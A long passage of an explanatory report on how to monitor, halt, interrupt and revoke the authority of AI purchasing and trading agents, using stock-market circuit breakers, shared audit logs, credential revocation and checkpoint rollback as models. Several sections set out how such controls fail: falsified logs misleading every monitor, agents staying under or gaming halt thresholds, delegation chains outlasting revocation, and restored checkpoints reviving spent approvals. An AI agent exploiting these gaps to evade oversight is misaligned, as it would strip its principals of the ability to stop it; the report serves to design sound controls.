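The CAT was built to reconstruct events afterwards. Firms have until 8 a.m. on the third day after a trade to correct their errors, and regulators receive the linked and corrected data by 8 a.m. on the sixth day. On that schedule, a record of the bakery's order would be ready almost a week after the mill had cut the cardboard, which is too late to prevent the loss but could help the companies divide it.

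A record that takes six days to arrive would still come in time for people to undo the harm from slower faults. The booksellers' price loop on Amazon may have run for about seven weeks before anyone noticed, and German gas stations' higher margins lasted for years.

WatersTechnology's *Audit Trail or Snail Trail?* quotes Stephen Elston, a consultant whose analysis found that, in some stocks, real-time monitoring would have produced warnings more than a minute before the worst of the 2010 crash. The analysis was done in hindsight and doesn't show how many false warnings the same method would give on ordinary days. FINRA, the brokers' self-regulatory body, argued that the SEC overvalued real-time reporting and that uncorrected data are less reliable. Rough data can still be good enough for an alarm if the response takes little effort and is easy to reverse, such as asking a manager to check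 an order, but a fine or a lawsuit needs corrected data.

### Signals from the whole market

Some faults do not appear in any single chain of orders, however well the companies link their logs. When thousands of agents switch insurers in the same week, each switch is an ordinary purchase, so someone has to count the switches across chains to notice the surge.

Suppose 10,000 households each have a 1% chance of switching in a normal week, independently of each other. About 100 will switch, usually between 80 and 120. A week with 200 switches would be far outside the normal range, even though 98% of households did not switch. The count doesn't show what caused the increase. A well-advertised discount would have the same effect, so whoever monitors the count needs to know how it varied in earlier years.

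The number of transactions can be a poor guide on its own, because a faulty or hijacked agent may place its usual number of orders with the wrong recipient. Nagaraj and Lee show mathematically that adding more monitors of activity rates does not help in such cases, and that at least one monitor has to track where the actions are directed. Tomašev and colleagues suggest tracking which agents deal with each other and looking for groups whose links become permanent and heavily used, in order to detect networks that are gaining new abilities. The same information would also show when many firms' agents had come to depend on one supplier.

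Similarity between agents is harder to interpret. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026) simulated trading agents that different firms had trained on overlapping data. The correlation between their positions was about the same in calm and stressed markets, but the risk of simultaneous large losses rose from 39.2% to 79.3% under stress. A supervisor who tracked only the correlation would have had no warning. Ross and colleagues want auditors to test models in groups as well as individually. They found that models from different companies can be more alike than models from the same company, so a list of each firm's AI providers would not replace such tests.

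### Measuring correlation without pooling client data

Investment platforms will not share their clients' trades with each other. In October 2026, Kohli proposed a way for a supervisor to measure how similarly the platforms' agents trade. The supervisor would not see any client's data, because the calculation needs only a total.

Suppose agents trade for 10,000 clients, and each client's net trade is scaled so that a typical one is 1. If the trades are unrelated, most cancel out and the total is typically about 100. If every client makes the same trade, the total is 10,000. In general, if N clients' trades typically add up to T, the clients amount to

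N²/T² independent decision-makers

A typical total of 7,071 would mean that all 10,000 clients act like two.

The platforms can calculate the total without revealing their own figures by using a method called secure aggregation. In the usual version, each pair of platforms agrees on a secret random number, which one adds to its figure and the other subtracts. With three platforms, it might look like this:

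| Platform | True net trade | Random numbers | Reported figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +40 | +517, +331 | 888 |
| B | −90 | −517, +208 | −399 |
| C | +20 | −208, −331 | −519 |
| Total | −30 | 0 | −30 |

The supervisor learns that the platforms sold a net 30, but can learn nothing from the separate reports. The total can still reveal information about a client who is unusual, so the platforms also add a little random noise. This technique, called differential privacy, ensures that the published total would look almost the same if any one client were left out.

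The noise has little effect on accuracy when there are many clients. At the strictest privacy setting that Kohli tested, the median error in the number of independent decision-makers was 0.2% with 100,000 clients and 0.002% with 10 million. The noise mattered more when the total triggered an automatic limit on trading. With 100,000 clients at the strictest setting, it raised the share of days when the limit was in force by 23 percentage points.

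Measuring agents' total trading was more useful than measuring the correlation between their trades. Kohli simulated 240 different economies and tried to forecast the worst agent-driven market falls in the second half of each simulation from data in the first half. The correlation between agents' trades explained about 1% of the differences between economies, and the concentration of AI providers explained none. An index based on how much the agents' total trading varied, together with market volatility and the effect of trades on prices, explained 56%. A supervisor can obtain the trading total by the same private method.

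The index forecasts over years, and the simulated platforms report once a day, so it could help a supervisor set limits in advance but could not catch a crash that lasts 20 minutes. The protocol also assumes that the platforms do not collude with whoever adds up the figures. A platform that reported a false number would be hard to catch, because the method is designed to hide individual reports.

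Purchasing would be harder still, because firms would have to agree on common categories before orders for cake boxes and flour could be added together like trades in one share. Counting orders more than ten times the buyer's usual size would be simpler, and each firm could do that from its own log.

### Monitors that read the same log

People cannot read a shared log as fast as agents write it, so software would do most of the monitoring. Several monitors seem safer than one. If five independent monitors each miss 10% of faults, only one fault in 100,000 gets past all five.

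Monitors are not independent if they all read the same log. Nagaraj and Lee point out that a falsified log misleads all of them at once, so a fifth monitor adds almost nothing to the other four. If an attacker falsifies the log in 5% of cases, any number of monitors will together miss at least 5% of faults. To be independent, the monitors need different evidence. One could check the order log, another the bank's payment records and a third the warehouse's deliveries.

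A shared log would give a monitor the context that it lacks inside one company. The monitor might follow the trace from the mill back to the bakery and compare the 20,000 boxes with the 2,000 that the manager requested. The bakery would have to share the manager's request, which it may not want to do.

### Trade secrets, surveillance and agents outside the record

A complete record of who buys what from whom would be valuable to competitors. The box factory does not want the bakery to find the mill and buy from it directly, or the mill to know what the factory charges for a box. Keeping the contents at each company and sharing only hashes removes most of this problem, but the number and timing of entries still show how busy a company is.

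Sharing prices also carries a legal risk, because competition authorities may treat it as evidence of collusion. Two box makers that can see each other's prices in a common log can match them more easily. But researchers could detect the higher margins at German gas stations only because Germany publishes every station's prices. If an independent body held the record and gave competitors only delayed totals, investigators would keep much of the benefit, though competitors could still learn something from the totals in a market with only two or three sellers.

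The surveillance objection is stronger for household purchases than for share trades. An agent that shops for a household leaves a record of medicines, books and travel, and a central database of such records would be an obvious target for thieves and governments. The SEC spent years removing personal data that the original plan for the CAT had required, which suggests leaving names out from the start. The objection is weaker for trade between firms, though sole traders are also private individuals.

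A record can also miss the agents that matter most. A fraudster has no reason to register an agent, and an agent that works through an ordinary web browser may look like a human customer. Even among honest firms, coverage falls as chains get longer. If a random 80% of firms take part, the record covers every firm in only about half of three-firm chains and a third of five-firm chains. Chan and colleagues suggest that a certification system could warn an agent against dealing with others that lack certain safeguards, as browsers flag websites without a secure connection. But a seller that turns away uncertified agents loses their business, so each seller has a reason to wait until most buyers use certified ones.

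## Market halts and kill switches as models for pausing agents

An alarm prevents harm only if the agents then stop. Stock exchanges agree in advance when to stop, so they don't have to argue about it during a crisis. Their systems pause trading as soon as a number crosses a threshold, as Globex did in the Flash Crash. Some researchers and officials are considering a similar pause for AI agents, but the agents of the bakery, the box factory and the mill do not deal through a common exchange that could pause them.

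### How financial markets stop trading

US exchanges adopted market-wide halts after the crash of October 1987. Under the rules in force since 2013, all of them stop trading shares for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% below the previous day's close, and for another 15 minutes if the fall reaches 13%. If it reaches 20%, they close for the day. From 3:25 p.m., 35 minutes before the normal close, only the 20% threshold applies.

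Another rule, called limit up-limit down, covers individual stocks. Software takes a stock's average price over the past five minutes and sets a band around it, usually 5% each way for large companies and 10% for most others. Nobody can trade outside the band, so a stock with a $40 average and a 5% band can trade only between $38 and $42. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that stock pauses for five minutes.

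Other controls work on one firm at a time. SEC Rule 15c3-5, which Knight Capital broke, requires a broker's software to reject orders that exceed a preset credit limit or look like mistakes in price or size. The European Union's MiFID II rules, which took effect in January 2018, require a kill function that lets a firm trading by algorithm cancel all its unexecuted orders on every venue at once. Venues must also be able to cancel a firm's orders themselves, though neither kind of cancellation reverses trades that have already gone through.

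The controls on single firms are the easiest to apply to agents. The bakery can reject its own agent's order for 20,000 boxes without asking anyone. It can also withdraw its agent's open offers, but a kill function doesn't cancel an accepted order, just as it doesn't cancel an executed trade. A market-wide halt is much harder to copy because it works only if every venue stops together.

### Three tests of market halts

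The US market fell 7% on four days in March 2020, as the coronavirus spread, and each fall triggered a 15-minute halt in trading. A working group set up by the exchanges concluded in 2021 that the halts had calmed the market without causing harm, and recommended keeping the thresholds. However, the exchanges were judging their own rule, and nobody can know how those days would have gone without it. The halts may have made the fall more orderly, but on three of the four days the market closed lower than it had been at the halt.

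Price bands did worse on 24 August 2015. US shares opened far below the previous close after a plunge in China, and SEC staff later counted 1,278 pauses that day in 471 shares and exchange-traded funds (funds that hold a basket of shares and trade like a share). Traders normally keep a fund's price close to the value of its basket by buying one and selling the other. They could not do this reliably that morning because some of the shares in the baskets were paused or had not yet opened. One large fund that tracks the S&P 500 briefly fell 26%, while the index fell little more than 5%, too little for a market-wide halt. The exchanges have since changed their rules so that no venue may resume trading in a paused share until its main exchange has reopened it.

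Each pause could be justified for its own share, but together they made other prices less reliable. Agents that trade goods could have the same problem. If the mill pauses its agent while the box factory's agent keeps accepting orders, the factory will promise boxes it cannot make.

China's rule for halting its whole stock market lasted four trading days. From 4 January 2016, a 5% fall in the CSI 300 index of large companies stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% fall closed the market for the day. The index reached both thresholds on the first day. On 7 January it fell 5% within 15 minutes of opening, then reached 7% about two minutes after trading resumed. The regulator suspended the rule that evening. It said the halts had made the fall worse by encouraging people to sell early, though they were not the main cause.

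### The magnet effect

A trader who must sell 1,000 shares today has a reason to hurry when the index is down 6%, because at 7% the exchange will halt trading for 15 minutes and the price may be worse afterward. If many traders reason this way, their selling triggers the halt they wanted to avoid. Economists call this the magnet effect. The prospect of a halt can also have the opposite effect, since a buyer may be more willing to step in at 6% if a pause will soon interrupt any panic.

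In *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024) built a mathematical model of a market-wide halt. In the model, prices become more volatile as they approach the threshold, and they are more likely to reach it than if it didn't trigger a halt. Evidence from real markets is mixed. Cho, Russell and colleagues (2003) studied Taiwan's stock exchange, where a share's price could then move by at most 7% a day. Prices rose faster as they neared the upper limit, but the evidence that they fell faster near the lower one was weak. Arak and Cook (1997) studied futures on US Treasury bonds and found that prices near a limit were, if anything, more likely to turn back.

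The effect is hard to measure because a price that has fallen 6% is usually falling for a reason and might have reached 7% anyway. China's market had other troubles in January 2016, including a weakening currency and the approaching end of a ban on sales by large shareholders.

The distance between thresholds may matter more than the existence of a halt. China's two thresholds were only two percentage points apart, so when trading resumed, a small further fall was enough to close the market for the day. On 27 October 1997, the US thresholds were about 4.5% and 7%, and the market reached the second about 25 minutes after reopening from the first. US exchanges widened the gap the following year. In March 2020 the US gap was six points, and the market never reached the second threshold, although it closed 12% down on one of the four days when trading was halted. The shocks differed, so this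 comparison is only suggestive.

It is unknown whether language-model agents would rush to transact before an expected halt. A purchasing agent that has read a marketplace's rules might place next month's order early if it expects a pause. If many agents ran on the same model, they might all do this at once.

### What a halt needs

A market-wide halt depends on five conditions, and trade between agents rarely meets all of them.

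| Condition | US shares | Agents at different firms |
|---|---|---|
| Common venue | Separate exchanges that all stop together | Only inside a marketplace or payment network |
| Measurable trigger | The S&P 500 index | Each firm's own order sizes and spending |
| Identified participants | Registered brokers | Known partners, but also strangers |
| Authority | Exchange rules that the SEC has approved | Contracts, where the firms have them |
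| Restart rule | A fixed time, then a reopening procedure | None in common |

The payment system may be the closest thing these agents have to a common venue. Almost all x402 payments use the stablecoin USDC, whose code already lets its issuer, Circle, stop all transfers manually. This weakens the claim that nobody could stop a chain of transactions between agents. But a halt would also block payments by every other person and business that uses USDC. A factory with an order might also keep producing on credit, because stopping payments does not cancel orders.

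A marketplace could use the total number or value of orders as its trigger for a pause. That would be much less informative than a share index, because orders also jump for ordinary reasons, as those for cake boxes do before holidays. Outside a marketplace, each firm has only its own figures.

**Identity.** Identifying agents matters only when a halt is meant to stop some of them, such as faulty agents or those that run on a particular model. Reid and colleagues report that the technical standards for digital credentials are mature but that no widely trusted organization issues them to agents. They compare this with website security, where the nonprofit Let's Encrypt made certificates nearly universal by issuing them automatically and for free.

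US courts have generally protected exchanges from lawsuits over regulatory decisions such as trading halts. Reid and colleagues call the legal protection unclear for an operator that paused agents across many platforms, so it might have to pay for lost sales if the alarm proved false. They also found that no standards body had brought operators together to arrange joint halts. Many of the parts exist, including financial circuit breakers and the teams that coordinate responses to computer security incidents, but no arrangement operates across platforms with different owners.

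The three companies in the cake-box chain could agree in their contracts to pause any order that a partner reports as suspect, and to waive any claims for the delay. These terms would not cover a supplier that the bakery's agent had found a minute earlier.

The simplest rule for restarting is to resume trading after a fixed time, which avoids a debate about whether the danger has passed. But if the fault hasn't been fixed by then, trading resumes with it still present. Requiring an explanation first avoids this, but the halt may then last a very long time, as the long debate over the 2010 Flash Crash suggests.

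### Cryptocurrency and the missing venue

Cryptocurrencies trade day and night on many exchanges around the world, and no rule halts trading on all of them at once. Companies run some exchanges. Others, called decentralized exchanges, are programs on a blockchain that carry out trades without an operator.

On 10 October 2025, cryptocurrency prices collapsed after President Trump threatened an additional 100% tariff on Chinese goods. Many traders had borrowed to bet on rising prices. When a borrower's collateral no longer covers the debt, the exchange's software sells the position automatically, which lowers the price and can force the next sale. The data company CoinGlass counted about $19 billion of positions closed this way within a day. Bitcoin lost more than a tenth of its value, and some smaller coins briefly lost more than half.

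Part of the crash was specific to Binance, the largest exchange. The token USDe, which is meant to be worth a dollar, fell to about 65 cents there while staying much closer to a dollar elsewhere. Binance accepted USDe as collateral and valued it at the price on its own market, so the fall led to more forced sales. It later paid customers about $283 million in compensation. Pausing USDe trading on Binance might have prevented some of the damage, but pausing Bitcoin trading only on Binance would have done less, because traders could have sold on other exchanges.

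In *Mitigating Flash Crashes in DeFi*, Vander Vos of Circle agrees that a market-wide halt is infeasible in decentralized finance (DeFi), where financial services run as programs on a blockchain, because nobody controls every exchange. Vander Vos proposes putting the breaker in the token's contract, the program that carries out every transfer of that token. When triggered, the breaker sets a time five minutes ahead, and the contract rejects all transfers until then. Any exchange that has to move the token on the blockchain must wait, whether or not it agreed to the halt.

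The contract could check the price before every transfer, which would catch every large fall but make each transfer slower and more expensive. An outside price service, called an oracle, could check more cheaply, but an attacker who took over the oracle could freeze the token or prevent a freeze. Periodic checks would miss falls that happen between checks, and a careful manipulator could stay just below the threshold. If the token exists on several blockchains, messages between them would spread the halt to all of them. The token's community would vote on the thresholds and pay for the monitoring.

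Vander Vos's description of the control as impossible to bypass is true only of transfers on the blockchain. A company like Binance records customers' balances in its own database, so two customers can trade there without moving any tokens. Futures contracts can keep trading while the token is frozen, and they accounted for much of the forced selling on 10 October. A freeze would also stop borrowers from adding the token as collateral, so it could cause some of the forced sales it is meant to prevent.

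The idea is still useful for agents because it replaces a common venue with something every transaction must use. A payment credential or digital identity could serve the same purpose. The bakery's agent can find another seller, but it cannot pay that seller without a credential.

### Proposals for pausing agents

Tomašev and colleagues propose the most detailed design, a circuit breaker that would respond to signs such as a rapid rise in transactions between agents, one group of agents taking an unusual share of resources, or agents creating new tools at an unusual rate. The mildest response would raise the cost of transactions or limit how many requests particular agents can make. The strongest response would pause all non-essential activity in the system. Full operation would resume only after someone had classified the anomaly and, if necessary, contained it.

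A graduated response makes a false alarm less harmful, since it might only slow a few agents for ten minutes. But the design is for a controlled marketplace where every agent is registered to a verified owner, separate from the open internet and the ordinary financial system. Such a marketplace has the venue, identities and authority that a halt needs. The design is therefore useful for building a new marketplace but offers little help to three companies that deal with each other through ordinary messages.

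In her June speech, Breeden suggested that the Bank of England's current work on simulated markets, with the Bank for International Settlements and the Bundesbank, could explore whether markets need something like market-wide circuit breakers or kill switches to limit or stop trading if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. She proposed no threshold and did not say who would operate the switch. A switch that stopped all trading would resemble the halts that stock markets already have. To stop only AI models, an exchange would have to identify their orders. MiFID II already requires firms to label algorithmic orders, but the label does not show whether the algorithm uses a language model.

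In *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance*, a paper for the Jackson Hole meeting of central bankers, the economist Markus Brunnermeier (2026) argues that people may be unable to understand or predict how AI agents trade, while the agents learn to predict people. He recommends segmenting markets in advance to preserve a human fallback. A halt could then stop trading in the agents' segment while people kept trading in theirs. However, a segment that people rarely use may have too few buyers and sellers to cope when everyone suddenly needs it.

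### Delays before a deal takes effect

A delay does not require anyone to detect a fault at the right moment. The stock exchange IEX delays incoming orders by 350 microseconds to stop very fast traders from exploiting prices that are about to change. That delay is far too short for a person to intervene, but a rule for agents could require hours between agreement and production, with a longer wait for unusual orders.

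In the cake-box example, the bakery noticed the error at noon, three hours after the order. If the box factory had been required to hold unusually large orders for four hours before buying materials, the bakery would still have had an hour to phone that one company, and the mill would never have received an order. A delay early in a chain can therefore prevent the later steps, even without a common venue.

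A seller that voluntarily delays may lose business. The purchasing agents in the Magentic Marketplace experiments strongly favored the first offer, and buyers may prefer a supplier that starts work immediately. A mandatory clearance period would put all sellers in the same position, but it would also delay supplies that a hospital urgently needs. The delay also has to include hours when someone is watching, since a four-hour hold that begins at midnight may end before anyone arrives at work.

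Tomašev and colleagues also suggest small taxes on interactions between agents, modeled on proposals to tax financial transactions. At one cent per message, a ten-message negotiation over $860 of boxes would cost ten cents. An agent that sent 100,000 messages to test sellers' defenses would pay $1,000. The same tax would be large relative to many x402 payments, half of which are only a few cents.

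Delays matter most for irreversible actions. Nagaraj and Lee show in a mathematical model that no monitoring or circuit breaker used while a system is running can change the probability of an irreversible catastrophe, and that only measures taken beforehand can. They assume that intervention during operation does not affect how often irreversible actions occur. That is realistic for an x402 payment once the agent has signed it, but not if the firm adds a one-hour hold before the signature, because staff can then block the payment. The model is therefore a good argument for building in a hold beforehand, but a weaker one against circuit breakers in general.

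### False alarms and gamed thresholds

Serious faults are rare, so even an accurate trigger can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a marketplace checks for trouble every hour and halts trade whenever the check raises an alarm. If the check gives a false alarm 1% of the time, it will halt trade wrongly about 88 times a year. If there are also two real faults a year and it catches both, only 2 of its 90 halts are justified. Operators would soon be tempted to raise the trigger's threshold or switch it off.

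Requiring two independent warnings would reduce the false halts to about one a year. It would also miss more faults, because if each warning catches 90% of them, only 81% would trigger both. A marketplace could slow agents after one warning and stop them only after the second.

People will also be tempted to work around thresholds. If each agent may place ten orders an hour, a firm that registers 100 agents can place 1,000. Linking every agent to its principal, as Reid and colleagues recommend, would let the limit apply to all of a principal's agents combined.

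Someone might also trigger a halt on purpose. A box maker that has sold out could place fake orders to shut its rivals out of the marketplace in the busiest week of the year. Tomašev and colleagues suggest requiring agents to deposit money before they take on high-stakes tasks and to forfeit it if they act maliciously. Extending this to large orders would make such an attack more expensive, but it would also exclude small firms that cannot spare the deposit.

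Tomašev and colleagues would keep the details of monitoring secret from the agents. A secret threshold is harder to evade, and traders who don't know it can't rush to trade before it is reached. But stock exchanges publish their thresholds, partly so that firms can plan for a halt and check that the exchange applied the rule fairly. A marketplace could publish what happens during a pause but choose the exact threshold at random each day within a known range. Agents could still stay below that range.

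### Essential services and half-finished deals

A stock market can close for 15 minutes without disrupting food supplies, but pausing purchasing agents could interrupt deliveries of food or medicine, and the harm would grow with the length of the pause. Tomašev and colleagues propose exempting essential activity, which requires someone to define it. A mill's agent may receive identical orders for flour that will go to a hospital kitchen and flour that will go into cakes, though only the first seems essential. If firms can label their own orders, they will have a reason to call all of them essential.

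A sudden stop can itself be a serious incident. Breeden cites the security company CrowdStrike's faulty 2024 software update, which disrupted businesses around the world, as a repair that caused an outage. She asks whether banks need systems that let one institution take over another's basic functions during a disruption, as Ukrainian banks arranged in 2022. For purchasing agents, the equivalent might be a list of regular orders that ordinary software can repeat during a pause, and staff who still know how to place the rest. A firm that has dismissed those staff will find it much harder to agree to a halt.

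A pause can also interrupt deals in progress. An exchange can pause between trades because it matches a buyer with a seller in a single step. A purchase by agents has several steps, and a pause may come after the bakery has paid but before the factory has confirmed the order. Suppose 1,000 pairs of agents are each negotiating a 50-second deal, with the last five seconds between payment and confirmation. An immediate stop at a random moment would leave about 100 buyers who have paid but don't know whether they have an order.

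The agents could instead finish their current deals and start no new ones. All of them would then stop within 50 seconds, and no deal would be left half-finished. But if the agents were making faulty deals, up to 1,000 more could go through, worth $860,000 if each cost $860 like the cake boxes. A better rule would let an agent continue only if it has already paid and make every other agent stop at once. In the example, about 100 deals would go through and the other 900 would end before any money moved. Both sides' software would have to record which step each deal has reached and apply the same rule.

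## Interrupting agents and revoking their authority

A marketplace can set one stopping rule for all its agents, but two firms that deal with each other directly have to end a half-finished purchase themselves. Suppose a bakery's agent has offered a box factory $860 for 2,000 boxes, and the signed offer stands until 5 p.m. The factory's agent hasn't accepted, but it has reserved time on a printing press and asked a mill to hold some cardboard. At 2 p.m. the bakery's manager learns that the bakery is changing its logo, so the boxes would be useless.

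The manager might mean any of four things by "stop the agent." Canceling the task means asking the factory's agent to stop working on this order. Stopping the program means shutting down the bakery's agent. Revoking the authority means withdrawing that agent's permission to buy. Rolling back the state means restoring its memory and files to an earlier moment.

| Operation | Effect at the bakery | Left undone at the box factory |
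|---|---|---|
| Cancel the task | The agent keeps running and can start another purchase | Its agent may refuse or act too late, and may not release the press and cardboard |
| Stop the program | The agent sends nothing more | The offer still stands, and the factory can accept it until 5 p.m. |
| Revoke the authority | The agent still runs, but anyone who checks its authority will turn it away | The offer looks valid unless the factory checks again |
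| Roll back the state | The agent has no record of the offer and may make it again | Everything |

None of the four reliably withdraws the offer, because the factory must be sent a separate message before it accepts. If the manager shuts the agent down first, somebody has to send that message by hand. The manager would do better to remove the agent's permission to buy but let it withdraw offers, then shut it down once the factory has confirmed the withdrawal. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, calls removing only some of an agent's permissions "narrowing". It is one of six interruptions in Tallam's design, along with pausing, asking a person, changing the action, deferring it and rolling it back. The design is for agents inside one company, so it can control what the bakery's agent does next but cannot make the factory release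 the cardboard.

### Signals that the other side may ignore

The current protocols and identity standards offer five ways to interrupt an agent or limit its authority.

| Mechanism | What it does | Can the receiver carry on? |
|---|---|---|
| A2A task cancellation | Asks the other agent to stop a task | Yes. The other agent should try to stop, but may answer that it can't |
| MCP cancellation notice | Tells the other side that the sender no longer needs a result | Yes, if the work is finished or cannot be canceled |
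| AP2 mandate expiry | Sets a time after which a mandate is invalid | No, if the receiver checks the mandate properly |
| OAuth token revocation | Tells the server that issued a credential to invalidate it | The issuer has to comply, but a supplier may never hear of it |
| Shared Signals notice | Tells another firm that a login or credential has changed | Yes. The receiver decides what to do |

A2A leaves each agent's inner workings to its operator, so if the factory's agent reports the task as canceled, the bakery still doesn't know whether the factory has released the press.

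Under the November 2025 version of MCP, the sender of a cancellation notice gets no confirmation and should ignore any result that arrives afterward. This is harmless for a database search, but if the tool places orders, the ignored result could be an order confirmation. The harness should therefore check with the supplier whether the order went through.

AP2 relies on expiry to end a mandate because a signature stays valid even if the signer changes their mind. To withdraw a mandate before it expires, the manager has to notify whoever checks it. For the payment, that is the credential provider, which could then refuse to release a payment credential.

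Many online services use the OAuth standard to give a program limited access to an account through a digital credential called an access token. A 2013 revocation standard requires issuers to be able to cancel the longer-lived credentials that programs use to get new access tokens, but only recommends that they be able to cancel the access tokens themselves. Many suppliers also check a token's signature on their own servers without contacting the issuer, so they keep accepting a revoked token until it expires. A separate standard describes how they could check with the issuer each time.

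The OpenID Foundation completed its Shared Signals Framework in September 2025. The bakery's identity provider could use it to notify the factory as soon as the manager withdraws the agent's access, so the factory would not have to keep checking whether the access is still valid. But the two firms must set up the connection beforehand, so the notice would not reach a supplier that the agent found a minute earlier.

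### How long a withdrawn agent can keep buying

If a credential lasts T minutes and nobody checks it again after issuing it, an agent can keep acting for up to T minutes after the manager withdraws its authority, or about half of T on average if the withdrawal comes at a random moment. At 50 seconds a deal, a 60-minute credential leaves time for up to 72 unwanted orders of $860, or about $62,000, while a five-minute credential leaves time for up to six. This delay is part of S, the time until a stop reaches every agent.

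Delegation can lengthen the delay. Say the bakery's agent receives a 60-minute credential at 10:00, and the manager withdraws its authority at 10:01. At 10:59 the agent delegates its authority to a second agent, which receives a new 60-minute credential, and at 11:58 the second agent does the same for a third. The third agent can act until 12:58, almost three hours after the withdrawal. In the worst case, the delay is close to the combined lifetimes of all the credentials in the chain.

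A simple rule prevents this: no credential may outlast the one it came from. All three agents in the example would then have to stop at 11:00. Tallam's design also limits each agent to the unexpired permissions that everyone before it in the chain holds. Applying the rule between firms is harder, because the second and third agents may belong to companies that issue their own credentials.

Reid and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which the delay lasts for the rest of a negotiation. A company authorizes its purchasing agent to spend up to $20,000 on server hardware. Partway through a few days of talks with the seller's agent, the company realizes that the limit should have been $10,000 and corrects it in its identity system. But the agent checked its limit only at the start, and it closes a deal for more than $10,000. The only practical remedy left is the marketplace's dispute process.

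In this case, people noticed the mistake and knew how to fix it before the agent had agreed to anything, so D and A ended in time, but the correction never reached the agent. The seller could not have caught the problem, because it had no access to the buyer's identity system. An AP2 mandate would not have been enough either. The buyer would have signed a limit of $20,000, so a $15,000 purchase would have passed the check until the mandate expired or somebody withdrew it.

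Reid and colleagues recommend that the agent ask for confirmation just before it commits. This leaves very little time for the limit on its authority to change unnoticed. They also suggest that both agents exchange a structured statement of the terms before the confirmation, so that each principal has something to review.

### Short-lived credentials and long negotiations

Short-lived credentials limit the delay even if nobody sends a revocation notice, but an agent that works for days has to renew them many times, and any renewal can fail. Over a three-day negotiation, an agent renews five-minute credentials 864 times and one-hour credentials 72 times. If each renewal works 99.9% of the time, the chance of at least one failure is 58% with five-minute credentials and 7% with one-hour ones.

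Most of those failures would be harmless because the agent could retry a few seconds later. A longer outage at the issuer is more serious because it stops all of the firm's agents, including those working properly in the middle of a deal. An agent that can't renew its credential may also be unable to withdraw an offer it no longer has authority to make, which is another reason to keep permission to cancel separate from permission to buy.

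Renewal helps only if it involves a real check. If the issuer's software automatically extends every credential with the old $20,000 limit, the agent can overspend no matter how soon each credential expires. If a person has to approve each renewal, five-minute credentials would require too many approvals to be practical.

For purchases, it is probably better to check an agent's authority at the moment of commitment. The agent in the hardware case sent many messages but made only one binding commitment, so one check would have been enough. The check should add little delay. Tallam's prototype decides whether to allow an action in less than ten microseconds, and even a query to another firm's server would be quick compared with a 50-second deal.

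A seller faces a difficult choice when the buyer's issuer doesn't answer. If it goes ahead, the agent may no longer have authority, but if it refuses, it loses the sale. Shops have long had the same problem with payment cards, and many accepted small payments without contacting the bank. The box factory could similarly accept an $860 order during an outage but hold one for $8,600.

### Restoring an agent's own state

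Firms also need to undo what an agent has already done. *Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a business survey in which 79% of respondents had reversed an agent's action, though that figure doesn't show how many of the actions involved another firm. The basic tool is the checkpoint, a saved copy of the agent's state that its operator can restore. Of the 12 checkpoint systems the paper examines, some save the conversation and the agent's progress, others save its files, and a few save an entire virtual computer with its running programs.

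*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the more thorough designs. The agent changes a private copy of the firm's files, and outgoing messages and payments wait in an outbox. Before anything leaves, software checks the whole task, including which information led to which action. It then either applies the changes and releases the messages and payments, or discards everything.

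In 15 trials based on five scripted failures, Cordon rolled back the agent's local changes in a median of 4.17 milliseconds, and the agent could continue its work correctly every time. Restoring the files with Git, a common tool for tracking versions of code, took about 11 milliseconds, but the agent could never continue afterward because Git doesn't track every file. A more thorough Git cleanup worked in 12 of the 15 trials. From the failed step to the final check, Cordon took 179 milliseconds and the Git methods took roughly 100 to 110, a difference that would not matter to a purchasing manager.

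Chen and colleagues also ran 45 risky tasks, and Cordon stopped the harmful action in all of them before it took effect. Methods based on existing defenses stopped 14. The comparison probably overstates Cordon's advantage, since the tasks came from the kinds of risk it was designed to address.

An outbox would help the bakery when its agent is about to pay. It would help less during a negotiation, because the factory can't answer an offer still waiting in the outbox. In a ten-message negotiation, the bakery's agent has to release about five messages before there is a complete deal to check.

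A checkpoint also has to predate the mistake. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examined 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. The first mistake typically came 18% of the way through a run, and the median gap between the mistake and the visible failure was 67% of the run. If the bakery's agent misreads the quantity in its first step, restoring it to just before it signed the order won't correct the misreading.

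Restoring the agents' own state to just before the first mistake would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In 56 others, the mistake was in a plan or policy that the agents would have followed again. These numbers are rough because a language model classified the runs and marked fewer than half of its classifications as high-confidence. The tasks were also mostly research questions rather than purchases.

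### Payments that happen twice

Restoring a checkpoint can cause harm. Suppose the bakery's agent pays $860, and its program crashes before recording the payment. The operator restores the last checkpoint, which shows an approved order and no payment, so the agent pays again.

Banks and payment companies have a standard protection against duplicate payments: each request carries a unique reference, and the bank ignores a second request with the same reference. This works well with ordinary programs, which resend exactly the same request. But a language model rewrites the request and may invent a new reference, which would make the bank treat the two requests as separate payments.

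*ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a simulated bank. The agent repeated the payment in all ten trials in which the researchers restored it to a checkpoint from before the payment, and in none of the ten trials without a restore. The test used one model and one agent program, but Wu and colleagues also produced a double payment under one approval with a different agent framework.

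Restoring an agent to an earlier checkpoint can bring back authority as well as payments. Zheng and colleagues gave an agent a single-use approval. After the agent used it, the researchers restored an earlier checkpoint, and the agent held the approval again. A server that checked only the signature accepted it a second time in both trials, while a server that kept a list of used approvals rejected every attempt. The same thing could happen in the hardware case if an operator restored the purchasing agent to a checkpoint from before the correction, because the agent would again work with a $20,000 limit.

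Keeping the payment reference outside the restored state would prevent many duplicates. Ordinary software in the harness could create the reference once per approved order and attach it to every attempt. Wang and colleagues cite the LIMBO benchmark, in which attaching a fixed reference to every action that changes a record reduced duplicates from 28% to 4%. Zheng and colleagues instead propose having a second language model compare each new request with a log of earlier ones. They haven't built this yet, and the second model could also make mistakes.

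### Undoing a deal across two firms

Database engineers have worked for decades on getting separate systems to either all carry out a transaction or all abandon it. In *two-phase commit*, a coordinator first asks every participant whether it is ready. The bakery's system sets aside $860, the factory's system reserves the press and the cardboard, and both answer yes. The coordinator then tells both to go ahead. If either had answered no, the coordinator would have told both to release what they had reserved.

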